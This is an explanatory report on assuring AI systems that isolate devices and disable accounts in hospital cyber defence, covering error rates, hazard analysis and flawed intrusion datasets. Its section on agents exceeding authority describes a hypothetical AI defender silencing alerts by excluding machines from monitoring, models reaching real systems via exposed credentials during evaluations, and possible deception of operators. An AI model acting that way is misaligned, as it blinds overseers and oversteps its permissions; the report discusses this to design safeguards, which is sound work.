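# Assurance for AI systems that take live actions in cyber defence

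## What an AI defender does and why its safety has to be shown

An AI defender is an AI system that chooses and carries out defensive actions in a computer network, together with the tools and permissions it needs to do so. It may cut a laptop off from the network, block an internet address or disable a user's account. Security staff call such actions containment because they stop an attack from spreading. Most security software just raises an alert when something looks wrong and leaves the response to people.

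A detector's false alarm wastes some of an analyst's time, but one that triggers containment can leave a hospital ward without its blood results. Anyone who wants to let an AI system trigger containment therefore has to show beforehand that its actions will be safe enough, and good results on old attack data are only part of the evidence needed.

### One attack, from first alert to containment

In an invented example, a group of hospitals has office laptops, nurses' workstations, laboratory machines and the servers that support them. Each device runs endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software that records the device's activity, detects attacks and can act on the device. Late one night, a clerk in the billing office opens an email attachment. The document starts a command-line tool that comes with Windows, and the tool downloads a program from an address that no one in the group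 has ever contacted. The EDR matches this sequence to a suspicious pattern and alerts the security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that monitor the organisation's alerts and respond to attacks.

The alert joins a long queue of alerts, many of them harmless but identical in appearance, because the group's own technicians use the same command-line tool to install updates. Attackers like such tools because their use looks routine. Microsoft describes an attack on one of its customers, QNET, in which the intruder used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch malicious code. Security professionals call this technique "living off the land".

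An analyst who opens the alert has to find out whose laptop it is, what the downloaded program did and whether a technician was at work. Meanwhile the intruder copies passwords from the laptop and tries them on other machines. If one of the passwords belongs to an administrator, the intruder can reach the server that checks everyone's login. From there the intruder can launch ransomware in every hospital at once, encrypting files and holding them for payment.

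Containment breaks this chain. The analyst isolates the laptop and disables the clerk's account so that the intruder can get no further. In Microsoft's version of isolation, the device loses most network traffic but keeps its link to the security services, so staff can still investigate. An AI defender takes the same steps in seconds, at any hour. It cuts off a laboratory machine just as quickly if it mistakes a technician's update for an intrusion.

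### Four kinds of automated defender

The simplest automated defender is a fixed playbook, a set of rules that staff write in advance. For example, a rule might isolate an office laptop and call the analyst on duty if the EDR reports ransomware on the laptop. A playbook contains no AI model. Anyone can read what it will do, but it is of little use in situations its writers did not foresee.

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases, here into attacks and harmless events. It usually gives each case a score, and a score above some threshold triggers an action that people chose beforehand. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption is an elaborate example. It merges signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, identifies the devices and accounts that the attacker controls, and contains them. Its models range from decision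 trees to small language models.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of a network, takes an action, such as isolating or restoring a machine, and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions based on observations, to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Mistakes during training could disrupt a working network, such as a hospital's, so researchers train agents in simulated networks called gyms. They also have to score every outcome, deciding, for example, how many points to deduct for a lost laptop and how many for a healthy server that the agent switched off. A 2023 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the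 Alan Turing Institute in London lists defining rewards among the field's technical problems and describes the agents of the time as rudimentary compared with the complexity of real networks.

Agents built on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it, work in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model the alert and a list of tools. The model writes a request, perhaps for the clerk's recent logins, and the software runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the model requests a containment action or closes the alert. Nobody has to list the possible situations in advance, but this flexibility has drawbacks. The same alert can lead to different steps on different runs, and the attacker supplies some of the text the model reads, such as file names and emails.

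Designers mix these approaches. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) describes a design that grew from a NATO research project. The agent draws up several plans and weighs their risks, but falls back on simple "condition-action" rules when it has no time to deliberate.

### Error rates at the hospital group

Suppose that the hospital group's AI defender judges 20,000 alerts a day, of which 2 belong to real attacks, and that it may isolate devices. Before giving it that permission the group ran a back-test, an evaluation on records of past attacks and past normal activity. The system caught 99% of attack alerts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, like the hospitals. If the rates held in live use and each flagged alert led to one isolation, an average day would look like this:

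| | Device isolated | Device left alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts from real attacks | 1.98 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Harmless alerts | 20 | 19,978 | 19,998 |
| All alerts | about 22 | about 19,978 | 20,000 |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of attack alerts on which the system acts, here 1.98 out of 2, or 99%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless alerts on which it acts, here 20 out of 19,998, or 0.1%. *Precision* is the share of its actions that respond to a real attack, here 1.98 out of about 22, or 9%. Harmless alerts outnumber attack alerts by about ten thousand to one, so even a 0.1% error rate on them leads to far more wrong isolations than correct ones. Over a year the AI defender would isolate devices about 8,000 times, and about 7,300 of those would be *mistaken actions*, which are defensive actions taken where there was no attack or against the wrong target.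 It would also fail to act on about seven attack alerts a year.

A "99%" given without a definition can refer to more than one of these rates. Microsoft reports a confidence of 99% or higher for its containment actions, by which it means precision measured on production data. To reach that precision with two attack alerts a day, the hospital group's system could flag only about one in a million harmless alerts, compared with about one in a thousand now. Microsoft's figure is self-reported and does not measure how many attacks the product misses.

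Assurance is the work of giving people justified confidence that a system they must rely on will behave acceptably. It draws on tests, analysis and review, and it applies to a particular use. For example, confidence that an AI defender will isolate office laptops acceptably does not justify the same confidence about servers.

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In its case, the hospital group would have to explain, among other things, why 20 mistaken isolations a day are tolerable, or what will keep them from doing harm.

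### Why organisations want machines to act

Speed is the main reason. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in July 2026 that AI lets attackers finish in minutes work that once took weeks, leaving defenders less time to detect and contain them (Muncaster, 2026, *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*). The same month, SecurityWeek quoted the agency as saying that it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks carry out a complete intrusion in real systems, though it expected them. By its annual review that autumn, the NCSC rated AI "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

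The other constraint is a shortage of staff. Kott argues that the number of systems that need protection is growing far beyond the number of people who can defend them. The hospital group's 20,000 alerts a day come to about 14 a minute around the clock, far more than a small team could investigate one by one.

Commercial products already act without human approval. Microsoft was advertising automatic attack disruption as "on by default" some years ago, and its current setup instructions recommend full automation. Even under semi-automation, the next setting down, attack disruption can act without manual approval. Microsoft advises customers to exempt only a limited number of devices. According to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, Microsoft added automatic isolation of workstations as a preview feature in May 2026. The isolation lifts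 after a time limit.

Only three years earlier, CSET found that no one had deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally. The discrepancy is largely one of definition. CSET meant systems that compose their own courses of action, up to making high-stakes decisions without prior approval, whereas attack disruption picks from a short list of containment actions. This narrower kind of autonomy is in everyday use and can still cut off a laboratory machine by mistake.

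The British government wants to go much further with Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that the NCSC is developing with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. "Red" agents would probe systems for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend them in real time, under the control of the organisations that own the systems. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* lists six functions that the plan requires. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities does not. The July plan gave no dates, although GCHQ's director had earlier spoken of having a capability in operation within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. By November the project had £60 million for a first phase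 that will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The NCSC will supply the platform and threat intelligence, and security companies and open-source developers will build the agents.

Practitioners cautiously welcomed the plan in Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*. Michael Adjej of the security firm Illumio doubted that organisations with old equipment and slow patching could defend themselves at machine speed, and warned that public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure might struggle to keep paying for it. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse, which tests clients' defences, pointed out that many break-ins begin with weak passwords and poor configuration, process failures that an AI agent might not flag. Both work for companies that sell security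 and so have a financial interest in where the money goes, but the NCSC itself concedes "significant delivery challenges". Their doubts are mostly about whether Cyber Shield will be delivered and address the right problems, while a harder objection came from inside the NCSC.

### Why defence is harder to automate than attack

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, made that objection in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026). He started from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) set out the argument that followed.

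An attacker has a clear measure of success, such as whether an exploit works or malware "calls home". Automated tools do well with a signal like that because they can try, check and try again. Defence often has no such signal. It also takes place on the live systems it is meant to protect, so a failed attempt usually has consequences. A patch can take down the VPN, the encrypted connection through which staff work remotely, and a new firewall rule can break a business function. Because mistakes can do so much damage and success is hard to measure, Chismon concluded that people must judge every action and take responsibility for it. He added that some boards would care little whether an intruder or a clumsy defence had brought the company's IT to a halt.

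When an AI defender isolates a healthy laptop, no attack spreads from that laptop afterwards, so the log looks much as it would after a successful defence. Unless someone investigates, such mistakes accumulate in the system's record as apparent successes. Reinforcement learning faces the same difficulty, because a defending agent is rewarded only for what its designers managed to specify, whereas an attacking agent can be rewarded for observable results.

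Chismon recommended that defenders start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat intelligence for analysts, and the post offers criteria for judging how risky it is to automate a given action. He called safe autonomous action an unsolved problem and warned organisations not to wait for a solution.

The case for acting at machine speed starts from the harm that delay causes. CSET gives the example of HermeticWiper, the malware that Russia launched against Ukraine on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Engineers had analysed it within hours, but it was still disabling computers at least a month later. CSET argues that detection alone is not enough, because defenders have to act before attackers reach their goals. The example is weaker evidence for autonomy than it looks, since a month is ample time for people to act. Kott argues more directly that malware may cut or fake the link between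 a system and its remote defenders, and that someone who has seized control of a moving car leaves only seconds for a response. That reasoning fits vehicles better than hospitals, whose SOC can usually still reach the network, but it does apply to ransomware that starts at two in the morning with one analyst on shift.

The NCSC as a whole does not think defenders are bound to lose either. In its annual report, which Martin covered in November, it says the "structural advantage will remain with defenders" because they own or operate the environment and can place instruments in it, change it and define acceptable behaviour. This is compatible with Chismon's argument. Because the hospital group owns its environment, it can test and restrict its AI defender, but it also bears the consequences of every mistake.

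Kott accepts that an agent may harm the systems it defends, and holds that this risk has to be balanced against the losses if the agent does nothing. A rough version of that balance shows where the disagreement lies. Assume that an analyst who reviewed each proposed isolation would always decide correctly, only later. Acting at once is then better than waiting when

p × L > (1 − p) × H,

where p is the probability that a flagged alert belongs to a real attack, L is the extra loss from waiting for the analyst, and H is the harm of isolating a device for nothing. At the hospital group p is the precision, 9%, so L has to be about ten times H. For a billing clerk's laptop at night the condition is easy to meet: isolating it by mistake costs next to nothing, and a delay may let ransomware into every hospital. For the server that checks everyone's login, H may be as large as L, because the hospitals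 stop working whether an attacker or the AI defender takes the server away. The back-test helps to estimate p. It gives no value for L or H, which depend on what each device does in the hospitals and on what fails when it goes offline.

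## Listing what the AI defender can do and what each action can break

The back-test counts mistakenly isolating a billing clerk's laptop the same as mistakenly isolating the login server. To distinguish such mistakes by the harm they could cause, the group needs a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system can lead to harm. The group does this analysis before deciding on any permissions. In interim advice of August 2026, the NCSC recommended that organisations first settle how much autonomy an AI agent needs and what could go wrong, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. They should examine the agent's prompts and tools, and the networks and services it can reach.

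### An inventory of actions

Staff start the inventory by listing everything the AI defender's accounts and tools permit, whether or not anyone intends to use it. A supplier may advertise only isolation, but the account the AI defender uses to isolate devices may also let it change security settings on all of them. The list is short for a playbook or a classifier. An agent that can run its own commands on a device could do almost anything there, so staff have to list what its commands could change, such as files, accounts, settings and connections.

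*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), a report on a NATO research group's workshop in Prague, describes an agent that can shut down a process, shut down or disconnect a whole computer, encrypt, scramble or destroy data, and restore the last known good state. It can also lock configuration files, restrict traffic by direction or address, and clone itself to survive an attack. A hospital has little reason to grant some of these powers, and listing them lets it rule those out early.

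The NCSC's criteria for judging how risky it is to automate an action are, as Martin lists them, reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The hospital group has to turn these words into questions that its staff can answer. It might take reach as the number of devices and people that one action affects, and impact as how much each of them loses. Criticality is then whether essential work depends on the target, predictability is how well staff can foresee the effects, and reversibility is how quickly and completely they can undo them. For eight common actions, their answers might look like this:

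| Action | Reach | Impact | Criticality | Predictability | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a process | One program on one device | The program stops and the user may lose unsaved work | Low on an office laptop, high on a laboratory machine | Good for familiar programs | Restart the program |
| Block an address | Every device behind the block | Users lose an outside service | High if a supplier of test results uses the address | Poor when several services share the address | Minutes |
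| Isolate a device | One device and everyone who relies on it | Most network traffic stops | Low for a laptop, extreme for the login server | Good for a laptop, poor for a server | Minutes, once someone notices |
| Disable an account | One person, or every program that logs in with the account | All access stops | High for a doctor on shift | Good for a personal account, poor for one that programs share | Minutes |
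| Restore a machine | One device | Hours offline | High for a server that stores records | Depends on the backup | Poor: newer data and traces of the attack may be gone |
| Change a firewall rule | Up to a whole hospital | Any service that the rule covers may fail | High | Poor, because rules interact | Minutes, if staff kept the old rule and can still reach the firewall |
| Install a patch | Every device that receives it | A restart, sometimes a fault | High on servers and medical devices | Fair after a trial on a few devices | Uneven: some patches are hard to remove |
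| Change a security policy | Every device under the policy | Protection becomes stricter or weaker everywhere | High | Poor | Seconds for the setting, but an intruder who got in meanwhile stays |

Most of these ratings depend on the target, so the group needs a list of its *critical assets* (the devices, accounts and services whose loss would stop essential work) and separate ratings for actions against them. A good rating on one criterion does not make up for a bad one on another. A policy change, for example, is quick to undo but can still leave every hospital exposed for an hour.

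The workshop report assesses risk by reach and impact, and says an agent's reach should not exceed what its mission needs. It also warns against assuming that a boundary will hold. Stuxnet, a worm built for one target system, still spread beyond it. The same caution applies at the hospitals to laboratory machines that everyone believes are on a separate network.

Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, writes that the NCSC considers it safe to start automating where the tool advises a person rather than changing systems itself, covers a limited set of systems, and makes mistakes that staff can easily undo. Automatically isolating office laptops meets the last two conditions but not the first.

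Even an action classed as "easily undone" needs care, because someone has to notice a mistake before anyone can undo it. With 20 mistaken isolations a day, the average number of healthy devices offline at any moment is 20 × T, where T is the average time in days until staff reconnect one. If reconnection takes half an hour, the average is about 0.4 devices. If it takes three days, the hospitals are missing an average of 60 devices at the same false-positive rate.

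### Four ways an isolation can do harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for analysing hazards that Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed for complex systems such as aircraft, where accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, recommends system-theoretic approaches for analysing the security of AI agents. These approaches suit an AI defender well because isolating a device can stop a ward's work if the ward relies on something else the device was doing, even when the alert is genuine and the EDR works perfectly.

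The analysis begins with the losses that the hospital group wants to avoid: harm to patients, theft of their records, and hospitals having to turn people away. It then identifies hazards, which are states of the whole system that can lead to such a loss. The two that matter most here are clinical staff being unable to reach a system they need and an intruder controlling a device that can reach other devices. Isolating a device can stop an intruder from reaching others through it, but can also cut staff off from a system they need.

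Next, staff draw the control structure, a diagram showing which people and systems give instructions to which others, and what information comes back. The AI defender instructs the EDR to isolate a device, and the EDR confirms that the device is offline. The SOC supervises the AI defender and can reverse its actions. But if the AI defender isolates a nurse's workstation by mistake, the nurse phones the IT service desk. Unless the service desk tells the SOC, the nurse's report reaches neither the SOC nor the AI defender.

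STPA then takes each control action and asks how it could cause a hazard in four ways: if the controller gives it wrongly, withholds it, mistimes it, or stops it too soon or keeps it up too long. Staff turn each answer into a requirement with a result they can measure. "Avoid disrupting care" would not qualify. For isolation, the answers might be as follows, with limits that the hospital group has chosen for itself:

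| How isolation goes wrong | Example at the hospitals | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Given wrongly | The AI defender mistakes an administrator's update for an intrusion and isolates the login server. Nobody can open a patient record. | When testers simulate attack alerts on every critical asset, no isolation takes effect without an analyst's approval. |
| Withheld | Ransomware on the billing clerk's laptop spreads to every hospital. | In trials with harmless imitation ransomware, the AI defender isolates the office laptop within one minute. |
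| Mistimed | The AI defender isolates a laptop an hour after the first alert, when the intruder has already copied patient records. | In trials, isolation comes before a tester can copy a set of dummy records from the laptop. |
| Stopped too soon or held too long | After a false alarm, a ward machine stays offline for days because nobody knows who should reconnect it. | No ward machine stays isolated for more than an hour unless a named analyst extends the isolation. |

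A *missed attack* is a real attack on which the AI defender does not act, or acts too late. The back-test's estimate of about seven missed attack alerts a year includes only alerts that the AI defender would leave alone. The back-test can still count an alert as caught if the AI defender isolates a machine after the records have gone. Acting very early is also risky, because cutting off one laptop may warn an intruder who already controls several others that the SOC has not found.

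The one-hour limit keeps ward machines from staying isolated indefinitely, but if a machine really is infected and the night analyst is busy, the isolation lapses and the attack resumes. Microsoft's preview feature, which lifts isolation after a set time, has the same trade-off. The hospital group could accept it on wards, where an offline machine does the most harm, and keep office laptops isolated until an analyst releases them.

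The last step is to look for causes, because one unsafe action can have several. The AI defender might isolate the login server because it mistook an update for an attack, or because the server moved to new hardware last month and the list of critical assets still shows the old machine. Better detection would help only with the first cause. Catching an outdated list requires a nightly check against what is on the network, because a test that uses a correct list would never reveal the problem.

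### Weighing harm from acting against harm from not acting

Failing to isolate a system can be as dangerous as isolating one wrongly, so the group cannot make its AI defender safe by making it less ready to act. WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, spread between computers and between networks without anyone steering it. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) estimates that it reached roughly 3 to 16 million computers but encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand, because a kill switch was activated. Many victims were also harmed by the failure to install a patch for the flaw, which Microsoft had released two months earlier.

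Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) argue that energy systems and other control networks need automated containment because even seconds of disruption can cause outages and safety hazards. A mistaken containment can also disrupt these systems for seconds, so it can cause the same harm.

In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019), working in a NATO research group, expect their military agent to take destructive actions such as deleting or quarantining software. They concede that nothing guarantees the availability or integrity of the computers it defends, because it may "break" a friendly computer or corrupt important data. They would weigh that risk against the death or destruction the enemy may cause if the agent does not act. They limit destructive actions to the computer where the agent resides and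 subject them to rules of engagement.

The military scenario is a vehicle, vessel or drone with unreliable communications and at least one computer that is known or suspected to be compromised. The military conclusion depends heavily on this scenario, because waiting is very risky and gains little when an intruder is probably present and no expert can be reached. At the hospital group, 91% of flagged alerts are harmless and an analyst is usually available, so the conclusion can't be applied there without a fresh calculation.

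Kott later applied the same balance to civilian systems, admitting that it is "a not fully comforting answer". He compares the agent to a robot that "must be given a chain saw". He expects that letting a human supervisor step in would make matters worse. If a pedestrian steps in front of a self-driving car, a passenger who seizes the wheel will probably do worse than the car, because passengers get less and less practice at driving. Cyber defence is even harder for people because there is so much data and events happen so fast. Kott would have people shape the agent beforehand, through its goals, training examples and tests, and adjust its constraints later without interrupting it.

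The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) gives nearly the opposite advice. It recommends human approval for high-impact or state-changing actions, and for destructive or irreversible changes such as restoring a system. Taken literally, this covers every isolation, since isolating a device changes its state. But the agency also envisages AI running several response playbooks at machine speed, with human oversight of high-impact decisions. Each organisation therefore has to decide which isolations count as high-impact.

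Kott's analogy is about interrupting a manoeuvre already under way. Approving an action before it starts is a different task, and it is manageable at the hospital group, where 22 proposed isolations a day is about one every 65 minutes. Approval delays the action, and the group can tolerate that delay better for the login server than for a laptop that is spreading ransomware.

### When an agent exceeds its authority

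An agent that plans its own steps can also take actions that its permissions allow but nobody authorised. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. These models were not defending a network, so the cases are weak evidence of how often an AI defender would overstep its task, but they justify listing the hazard.

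At the hospital group, an analyst might ask the AI defender to reduce the repeated alerts from laboratory machines by morning. If the defender has permission to change security policies, it could do this by excluding those machines from monitoring. The alerts would stop and the task would look finished, but the SOC would no longer see attacks on the laboratory. This is more dangerous than isolating a machine by mistake, because a nurse who can't use a machine has a reason to report it.

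A hospital cannot assume that its AI defender will not deceive its human operators, although Kott lists this among the properties of a proper agent. The hospital could require staff to verify the defender's actions from logs that it cannot alter, and never from its own account alone. It could also require that any attempt by the defender to change its own monitoring, permissions or limits fails and alerts the SOC. Testers can check both requirements with ordinary, loosely worded requests like the analyst's. The mechanism that blocks these changes has to sit outside the model because, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, the NCSC advises against relying only on safeguards built into a model or agent framework.

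### Noticing that the list is incomplete

Analysing actions one at a time can miss what happens when many occur together. The NATO workshop report gives the example of network gateways that each learn to slow down when traffic from a single source suddenly rises. This is sensible for one gateway, but if all of them do it in an emergency, the network slows just when people need it most. At the hospital group, a faulty software update could make hundreds of healthy machines look infected within minutes. Security software has caused large outages before, and an average of 20 mistaken isolations a day would not reveal this risk. The list therefore needs hazards for the group as a whole, with a requirement limiting how many devices may be offline at once.

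Hospital staff can find some gaps in the inventory by checking it against records they already keep. Every permission the AI defender has and every action in its test logs should have an entry. Staff can also review past outages and service-desk calls and check whether the inventory would have helped them predict each one. If a patch once stopped the blood bank's printers and no entry covers printers, other dependencies are probably missing too.

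Another check is to have two teams draw up lists independently and compare them. If one team finds *a* hazards, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is

N ≈ a × b / m.

The formula biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake can also estimate how many hazards two teams have missed. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and the other 24, with 18 in common. The formula gives an estimate of 40 hazards, while the two lists together contain 36, so about four remain unlisted. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the teams search independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to notice the obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones. Including a ward nurse and a laboratory technician in one of the teams makes the comparison more informative, because they know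 what stops working when a machine goes offline.

The workshop report predicts that autonomous agents will introduce "whole new classes of errors" into critical systems, which experience with older software will not reveal. An adequate list may therefore become incomplete within months. The hospital group should repeat the analysis whenever the AI defender gets a new model, tool or permission, and whenever a test or live incident causes harm that is not on the list.

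## Reading a score on past attack data

The hospital group knows from the hazard analysis what a mistaken isolation could break. Its only evidence of how often mistaken isolations would happen is still the back-test, in which the AI defender caught 99% of attack alerts and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless ones. Before relying on these rates, the group has to work out how many isolations they imply and check whether the records behind them are accurate. Even if the records are accurate, nobody knows what would have happened if the AI defender had acted, because analysts made the decisions in them.

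### From error rates to isolations

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged alert belongs to a real attack:

P(attack | flagged) = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of all alerts that belong to real attacks), t is the true-positive rate and f is the false-positive rate. At the hospitals, b is 2 in 20,000, or 0.0001, t is 0.99 and f is 0.001. The precision is 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.0009999), or about 9%, the same as in the daily counts.

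Better detection would hardly help. If the AI defender caught every single attack alert, its precision would rise from 9.0% to 9.1%. Lowering the false-positive rate makes a much larger difference, as these figures for the hospital group show, with detection held at 99%:

| False-positive rate | Mistaken isolations a day | Mistaken isolations a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 73,000 | 1% |
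| 0.1% (the back-test) | 20 | 7,300 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 2 | 730 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 0.2 | 73 | 91% |
| 0.0001% | 0.02 | 7 | 99% |

A precision of 90% therefore needs a false-positive rate of about 0.001%, a hundredth of the present one. This calculation generously assumes that detection stays at 99%. The usual way to reduce false positives is to raise the threshold above which the system acts, which also lets more attacks through. If a supplier quotes the detection rate at one threshold and the false-positive rate at another, the system will not achieve both rates at once.

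Axelsson made this argument in 2000 in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using a hypothetical small computer installation that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even if a detector caught all of these and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of alarms would be real. People who hear "99% accurate" tend to overlook how rare intrusions are, which is the base-rate fallacy in the title.

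Axelsson worried that staff would stop responding to alarms. He found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and steel mills, which suggested that most stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. An AI defender isolates the device whether or not staff trust it, so the loss of trust matters later, when someone has to decide whether to reconnect the device. At 9% precision, an analyst will typically release ten healthy devices for every infected one they find, and may soon release them all without checking.

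### How rare real attacks are

Axelsson had to assume his base rate, but Yang, Chen and colleagues measured one in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, using data from the SOC of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. They collected 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 and sorted the 14.4 million from the last 578 days by cause. Successful attacks caused 1,114 of these, or about 0.01%. That is just under 2 a day among 25,000 alerts, close to the hospital group's invented figures.

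The daily average doesn't show that all 1,114 attack alerts came from three attacks. A single attack in November 2021, in which an intruder entered a database server through an account with no password, produced 1,101 of them. A detector that recognised only that attack would have caught almost 99% of the attack alerts while missing two of the three attacks. The hospital group's 99% could have the same problem, because it is also based on alerts. The group should also count attacks, and credit the AI defender with a catch only if it acted in time to stop the intruder.

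Yang and colleagues traced another 27% of the alerts to failed attempts, mostly scans that the centre's router blocked automatically. At least 49% were benign triggers, where a detection rule correctly matched an event with a legitimate explanation, such as a scan by a security firm that the centre had hired. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%.

The result of a back-test can depend on whether failed attempts count as attacks. A system with the hospital group's error rates, judging the centre's alerts, would have a precision of about 7% if only successful attacks counted, and 99.7% if attempts counted too. Under the looser definition, the AI defender would be marked correct for isolating a laboratory machine merely because someone on the internet had scanned it. Yang and colleagues recommend separating successful attacks from attempts and benign triggers in test data, and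 including attack shares as low as 0.01% in evaluations.

Their own figure comes from one research centre with an unusually open network, and it leaves out EDR alerts, so a hospital can't simply adopt it. It does show how much research data can differ from the data in daily work. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tests detectors on 40,000 harmless network connections and 14,642 from attacks, so 27% of the test cases are attacks. Such a mixture is reasonable for comparing detectors because it contains enough attacks to measure how many each one finds. But a system with the hospital group's error rates would have a precision of 99.7% on this test data and 9% at the hospitals.

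### Wrong and missing labels

A back-test compares the AI defender's decisions with labels that mark which alerts were attacks. People often have little information when they assign those labels. The most persistent "attacker" in the Illinois records was active on 573 days. Yang and colleagues found that it was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system. A back-test that took its labels from the blocking system would have counted every action against this scanner as a success.

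Small label errors matter because the AI defender's measured false-positive rate is also small. If one in every thousand alerts that the hospital group labelled harmless was really part of an attack, there would be as many wrong labels as false positives. Some of the 20 "mistaken" isolations a day might then be correct. Only a fresh investigation can settle this, and Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, recommend examining the false positives or a random sample by hand. They also warn against removing uncertain cases from the test data, which the AI defender will also have to decide about in live use.

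Labels also take time to become final. At the Illinois centre, investigating an attack took 53 days on average and 253 days in one case. If the hospital group includes last month's alerts in its back-test, it will score the AI defender against labels that may still change.

Attacks that nobody noticed are a bigger problem, because checking flagged alerts will not find them. Of the 11 successful attacks at the Illinois centre during the four years, 4 set off no relevant network alert. In two of these cases the owner of a stolen account noticed, and in the other two the warning came from elsewhere, such as a mailing list for network administrators. These intruders had done quiet things like stealing meeting notes or sending a few phishing emails. If the hospitals are similar, 4 attacks in 11 would leave no alert for the AI defender to judge. If it acted on 99% of the others, it would respond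 to 63% of all attacks, but its back-test score would still be 99%.

Researchers without access to a SOC's records usually turn to public datasets, where the attacks are staged and the labels should be reliable. A popular one is CICIDS2017, which the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded over five days in a small test network with simulated users and attackers. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen went back to the raw traffic to check how the institute had turned it into a dataset.

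Each row of the dataset is a flow, a set of statistics that summarises one network connection. The institute's software ended each flow too early, when one side had finished sending, and stored the few leftover packets as a separate flow. These meaningless fragments make up 25.9% of the dataset. One simulated attack, with 230,000 flows, could not have worked, because the attack tool closed the connections it needed to hold open. The labels relied on addresses and times alone, so any connection between an attacker and a victim during an attack counted as malicious, even if it carried no data. When Engelen and colleagues required malicious flows to carry data, the number labelled as password-guessing attacks on a website fell from 1,507 to 151.

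They then trained the same type of classifier on the original and the corrected data. On the original data it found only 45% of the botnet flows (traffic from machines under an attacker's remote control). In two thirds of these flows the attacker's server had refused the connection, and the classifier had learned to recognise refused connections. On the corrected data it found 99%. The overall score was 0.99 both times, because fewer than 2,000 of the dataset's roughly 2.8 million flows came from the botnet, so missing most of them did not visibly change the score. A hospital that sees only an overall score could miss a complete failure on the kind of attack it fears most.

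Later audits found more errors. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports mistakes in the labels and in the recording of the traffic. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) extended the search to the institute's larger 2018 dataset. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets and inconsistent timestamps among the faults that users of the two datasets have reported.

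Despite this, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, from November 2026, still lists CICIDS2017 among the most used benchmarks for network intrusion detection. The study uses the corrected version and also removes duplicates and flows with contradictory labels. This leaves few examples of some attacks. Only 104 flows from attacks on websites remain, 32 of them for testing, so a single flow changes the detection rate for these attacks by about three percentage points. Two other kinds of attack, with 36 and 11 flows, were too rare to include.

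### Shortcuts in artificial traffic

Correct labels don't guarantee that a model has learned to recognise attacks. It may have found a shortcut, a feature that happens to separate attacks from harmless activity in the test data but has nothing to do with attacking. In a much-cited 2010 critique, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson gave a more general reason to distrust laboratory results. They argued that machine learning is good at finding more of what it has already seen, whereas a network defender also needs to find new attacks. Ordinary traffic also varies so much between networks, and from hour to hour, that a small artificial sample represents it badly. Finally, a detector can establish that an event is unusual, but the people running the network need to know whether it is harmful, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the "semantic gap".

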